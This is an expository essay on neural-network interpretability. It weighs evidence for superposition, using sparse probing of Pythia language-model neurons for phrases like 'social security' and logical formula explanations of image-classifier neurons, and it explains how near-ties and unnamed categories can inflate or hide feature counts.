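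Gurnee and colleagues found that no single neuron reliably indicated the phrase "social security" in ordinary text, but the summed activations of three neurons from one layer separated it almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Each of the three neurons also responded to other phrases, which differed from neuron to neuron.

The same approach could make OR-formulas more useful. Suppose three neurons have the formulas "water OR pool table", "water OR windmill" and "water OR closet", and each neuron has an activation of 1 for everything in its formula. Adding the activations gives 3 for water and 1 for each of the other things, so a threshold of 2 isolates water. A single formula shows only that one neuron responds to several things, so a researcher would need to compare formulas to find neurons that share a label, then check whether their sum detects water better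 than any of them alone.

Even without superposition, a group of neurons may predict "athlete" well where a single neuron predicts it badly, because each neuron may detect the athletes of one sport. Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which neurons are active together. If the neurons are separate detectors, only one is active for each athlete. The three "social security" neurons are all active for the same phrase, which rules out this explanation for them.

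Checking which neurons are active together can't rule out that the feature combines several simpler ones, as with the living female soccer player, because the neurons for those simpler features would also be active at the same time. For "social security", the obvious simpler features are the two words, but the neurons mostly stayed inactive when only one word was present. The neurons might still detect less obvious properties of the phrase, but this seems less likely than superposition because each neuron responds to so many unrelated phrases.

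Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the features might just be mixed across neurons, as in the first invented layer. The 50 neurons that best predicted each phrase did better than the 50 best random mixtures of neurons, which should not happen if the features lay along arbitrary directions. Bau and colleagues got a similar result for images when they rotated AlexNet.

Twenty-one phrases are far too few to show that the 70-million-parameter model has more features than its roughly 12,000 neurons. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models must need more features than they have neurons, because text contains so many names, facts and common phrases. GPT-3, for example, probably knows of more people than it has neurons (about 5 million). This is a strong argument, but it relies on what models can do and on the assumption that remembering each person takes at least one feature.

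The weights are some further evidence of superposition. In a simple model of how neurons could detect phrases in superposition, the neurons have large input weights and strongly negative biases. If a phrase that a neuron detects contributes 3 and an interfering one contributes 1, a bias of −2 keeps the first and removes the second. In all seven Pythia models, the combination of large input weights and negative biases was most pronounced in the early layers. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first quarter of the layers probably uses much more superposition than the rest.

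Phrases are an especially favourable case for superposition because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so two of them never interfere at once. Objects and colours can appear together in a photograph. The result for early layers of language models is therefore limited evidence about the last layer of an image classifier, where most published OR-formulas come from.

### What later work has settled

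In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They accept that researchers have repeatedly found polysemantic neurons and that sparse autoencoders have recovered millions of features, many of them easier to interpret than neurons. But they point out that such methods can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition.

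The size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary cannot serve as the missing count either. Researchers usually set it to a multiple of the layer's number of dimensions, often between 2 and 16 times, so it does not depend on how many features the network represents. The entries are evidence of superposition only if a researcher shows that enough of them are separate features, which is difficult because larger dictionaries split features into finer ones.

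Barez and colleagues also cite studies from 2025 and 2026 which found that the inner layers of a transformer's MLP blocks are easier to interpret. These layers have many more neurons than the surrounding vectors have dimensions. The finding fits the idea that features share neurons because space is short, but it also fits accidental sharing, which becomes less common as neurons are added. Other researchers have built networks in which only a few weights or neurons can contribute to each feature. Barez and colleagues therefore regard superposition as something that ordinary designs permit, not as inevitable in neural networks.

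### When different formulas score the same

*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* suggests another way to infer superposition from formulas. Its search covers every permitted formula, so it could find that several tie for the highest IoU, or that quite different ones come close. La Rosa and Gilpin think the neuron may in such cases encode "multiple parallel or more complex relationships" that the permitted formulas can't fully capture.

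They use "superposition" more loosely than Elhage and colleagues, to mean that a neuron may encode several relationships or combinations of concepts in its activations. This claim concerns a single neuron and does not involve the number of features in the layer, so it is closer to what most other papers call polysemanticity. Even if their argument from ties is right, it supports only the first step of the inference.

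Exact ties between formulas with different concepts are so far only theoretical. In every comparison where the best formula and the one from beam search contained different concepts, their scores differed. The exact ties were between formulas that joined the same concepts in different ways, as in the earlier example of flowers and ball pits. These ties don't show how many things the neuron responds to.

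Near-ties between different concepts do occur:

| Network and unit | Best formula | Formula from beam search |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unit 45 | (house AND NOT outdoor garage) OR roof (0.1633) | (house AND NOT manufactured home) OR roof (0.1632) |
| ResNet-18, unit 70 | (bed AND NOT brown) OR ball pit (0.0611) | bed OR ball pit OR pillow (0.0610) |
| AlexNet, unit 26 | (purple AND ceiling) OR pool table (0.0377) | pool table OR ball pit OR day care centre (0.0370) |
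| DenseNet-161, unit 9 | food OR sconce OR patty (0.0268) | bakery OR sconce OR lighthouse (0.0263) |

The two formulas for unit 45 both describe houses and roofs and differ only in a minor exclusion. Both formulas for unit 70 combine beds with ball pits. These may well be unrelated, but either formula alone shows this, and the near-tie adds only a choice between excluding brown and including pillows. For the last two units, all the scores are below 0.04. La Rosa and Gilpin note that such neurons match no concept clearly and that all the combinations score similarly. A near-tie can therefore also mean that the vocabulary describes the neuron badly.

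A broad category without a name would produce ties as well. Suppose a neuron detects open water and has 1,000 active pixels. The vocabulary has ten non-overlapping labels for kinds of water, and each covers 100 active and 400 inactive pixels. Any three of these labels joined with OR have an IoU of 300 / 2,200, or 0.136. There are 120 ways to choose three labels, so 120 formulas tie for the best score, although the neuron detects only one thing. The numbers would be the same if the ten labels were for unrelated objects.

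Checking whether the tied formulas cover the same active pixels is more informative. If they do, they describe the same activity, as might happen with beds and the pillows on them. If they cover different pixels, each formula is too short to include everything the neuron responds to. In the water example, "sea OR lake OR river" and "pond OR canal OR swimming pool" would cover different pixels and have the same score. The researcher would still have to find out whether the labels belong together.

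La Rosa and Gilpin propose four remedies, and each would help in a different way:

- **Longer formulas.** With ten terms, the water formula includes every label and reaches an IoU of 0.2, so the tie disappears. It would disappear for ten unrelated objects too.
- **Several formulas within a set distance of the best score.** The researcher would see all ten labels and might recognize them as kinds of water. This makes it easier to think of a category to test, though the list is long.
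- **Fewer restrictions on structure.** The search could then join two finished pairs. For example, "(grey AND water) OR (blue AND wall)" would describe a neuron that responds to grey water and to blue walls.
- **More expressive connectives.** Earlier work has used relative position, for example. A car detector that looks for windows above wheels could then have one description instead of a list of vehicles.

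La Rosa and Gilpin expect that capturing such behaviour would take both longer formulas and a freer structure, even though this makes explanations harder to read. But none of the four remedies adds a missing concept to the vocabulary. In their method, a connective can also never cover a location where both of the parts it joins are absent. So if a neuron responds to vertical rails on an unlabelled object, no formula of this kind can cover those rails, however long the formula is. When ties arise from an unnamed category, naming the category and giving it its own mask would be more useful.

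### What each mistake costs

Mistaking one category for several features packed into a neuron inflates the feature count, and this can make a layer appear to be in superposition. Three-term formulas for 512 neurons have room for 1,536 labels. The vocabulary has only 1,105 labels, but that is still more than twice the number of neurons. If the formulas used most of the vocabulary, a researcher who counted every label as a feature would find more features than neurons, even if each neuron detected exactly one category.

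An inflated count can also lead researchers to do unnecessary work, such as training a larger dictionary to separate rivers from lakes or redesigning the network to give each its own neuron, even though the network treats them alike. The inflated count can make the network seem harder to understand than it is, too. "Open water" is simpler than ten labels, and it also predicts the neuron's response to kinds of water that nobody has labelled.

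The opposite mistake, reading unrelated features packed into one neuron as a single category, hides features. If a researcher thinks a neuron detects only water and silences it to see how the network uses water, any change in how the network handles blue walls will look like an effect of water. The researcher will also overestimate how reliably the neuron indicates water in new images.

Silencing a neuron can reveal this mistake if the researcher also measures the effect on inputs outside the category. Gurnee and colleagues silenced a neuron that responds to French text in the 70-million-parameter model. The model's loss on French rose by about 8 per cent, while its loss on other text barely changed. This is good evidence that French is the neuron's main role. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron responds to only one thing, because a sufficiently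 rare feature barely changes any average. They recommend looking at the neuron's strongest activations in text that is expected to contain little French.

A neuron that activates outside its described category does not necessarily represent a second feature. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 above 0.95. When they counted all its activations, fewer than half were on such titles, and the rest were on section titles. The first description was too narrow, but the neuron still appears to detect a single category.

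Counting one feature as two is easier to correct than overlooking a hidden feature. A researcher who has listed rivers and lakes as separate features can compare the neuron's responses to them, which may show that they belong together. A hidden feature isn't on the list, so the researcher can find it only by testing the neuron on things outside the supposed category.
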